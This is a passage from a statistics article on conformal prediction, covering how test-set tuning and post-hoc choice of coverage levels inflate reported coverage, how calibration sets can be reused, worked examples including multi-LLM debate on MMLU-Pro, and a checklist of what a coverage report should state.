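If all 30 configurations had been equally good with independent errors, the inflation would have been about 4 points on RTE and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The measured inflation was lower, probably because some configurations were clearly better and their errors were correlated. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods gave the same configuration. On a separate collection of 2,000 similar photographs, the configurations chosen on the test set averaged 86.12% and those chosen on the validation set 86.16%, so the apparent advantage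 disappeared.

Fregonara and colleagues emphasise that tuning every model on the test set hardly changed the rankings and left the top model the same on every benchmark. That is reassuring for a leaderboard, but a coverage claim depends on the number itself. Inflation of two points would make a rule with 88% coverage appear to meet a 90% target. The study measured accuracy rather than coverage, so it indicates only the likely order of magnitude of the inflation. It also used random search, and Fregonara and colleagues note that methods that learn from earlier results could overfit more.

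### Choosing the coverage level after seeing the sets

A user may plan for 95% coverage, find that the sets contain too many labels, and settle for 80%. The stated level then depends on the calibration data. Suppose the user has 100 calibration photographs and keeps the 95% target only if the sets average at most two labels, which happens when the threshold is at or below some value t. If the true coverage at t is 95%, the user keeps the target in the 44% of calibration samples that give a threshold that low. True coverage averages 93.1% in those samples.

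*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* solves this with a simultaneous confidence band, which bounds true coverage at every threshold at once. The simplest band subtracts the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin given earlier, √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), from the empirical coverage on the calibration set. The user can look at the sets, choose any threshold and report the lower bound at that threshold. With 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 points. A user who chooses 90% coverage after seeing the sets must use the 943rd score as the threshold, compared with the 916th if the level had been fixed in advance. The guarantee requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution.

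A second band, by Lutz Dümbgen and Jon Wellner, is narrower at very high and very low coverage and wider in between. On aircraft wing noise data with 300 calibration examples, it gave shorter intervals for targets of 75% or more, so it is usually the better choice in practice.

The paper also outlines a less demanding approach, choosing α from the set sizes on a separate sample. But if the thresholds for those sets come from the calibration data, α still depends on that data, as in the two-label example. The user should choose α with provisional thresholds from the tuning set and only then compute the final threshold.

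### One calibration set for many predictions

The marginal guarantee holds for every new case, not just the first, provided that the cases are exchangeable and nobody adjusts the rule between them. Balinsky and Balinsky (2025) therefore overstate the problem with reusing calibration data when they argue, in *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?*, that the standard guarantee typically requires a fresh calibration set for each new prediction. However, predictions that reuse a calibration set all share one threshold, whose true coverage may be below the target.

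A larger calibration set reduces this risk. According to *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, the calibration set needs 3,448 examples for long-run coverage to have a 95% probability of being within one percentage point of 90%.

Balinsky and Balinsky obtain a high-probability coverage guarantee from the average score. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative score exceeds its expected value divided by α with probability at most α. They estimate the expected value on the calibration set and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. On CIFAR-10, the average of 5,000 calibration scores was 0.158. Adding a margin of 0.02 gave an upper bound of 0.178 on the expected value, which holds with a probability of about 98%. For a coverage target of 80% (α = 0.2), the threshold was 0.178/0.2 = 0.89.

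The resulting sets averaged 1.21 labels on 5,000 other images. Balinsky and Balinsky do not report the sets' coverage, but no set was empty, so each contained the classifier's top label. That label was correct for 86% of the test images, so coverage was probably at least about 86%, well above the target. The exact binomial calculation would give the same kind of guarantee with the 4,060th smallest score, which covers 81.2% of the calibration images.

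### A language-model example

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction sets to decide when a group of language models may answer without human review. Three models discuss a multiple-choice question over four rounds and state a probability for each option. An option's score is one minus its average stated probability. The system answers if the prediction set contains one option, and a person chooses if it contains several.

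MMLU-Pro is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. For each subject, Wang and colleagues set the threshold on half of the questions and measured coverage on the other half. Each half had 422 questions in economics and 566 in chemistry.

They also repeated the random split 20 times at a 90% target. Average coverage ranged from 88.7% to 91.0%. The beta-binomial formula predicts a standard deviation for a single split of 2.1 points in economics and 1.8 in chemistry, and they measured 2.3 and 1.3, respectively. With only 20 splits, these differences could easily be due to chance.

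The lowest average is harder to explain. For halves of about 400 questions, the standard error over 20 splits is about 0.5 points, so 88.7% is nearly three standard errors below the target. The lowest of several averages could still be this low by chance, but it would be worth checking how the code handles ties. Language models' stated probabilities are often round numbers, so many scores are equal. Code that drops options tied with the threshold, because of a strict inequality or a rounding error, would lower coverage.

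The coverage guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance. In use, the system may stop at the first round that leaves a single option, which means it chooses among four sets by their size. Wang and colleagues state that the guarantee does not extend to this. They report an accuracy of 90.0–96.8% for MMLU-Pro questions settled before the last round, but they measured this on the test questions and it is not guaranteed.

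For free text, a report also has to define what counts as covered. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) treats the claims left after filtering as a prediction set and computes the filter's threshold on a calibration set. A claim counts as correct if a factuality function, which may be a language model, rates it at or above a fixed level. Measured coverage therefore depends on that function's accuracy as well as on the filter.

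### What a coverage report must state

- The target coverage, the type of guarantee (with δ if it is a high-probability one), and whether the researcher fixed the target before seeing the sets.
- What counts as a covered case.
- Which data the researcher used for training, tuning, calibration and testing, how many examples each set had, and what population they came from.
- The rank or formula that determined the threshold.
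- The number of covered cases and the number tested, with an exact interval.
- How many rules, coverage levels and random splits the researcher tried on the test data.
- The average size of the sets and how much it varied.
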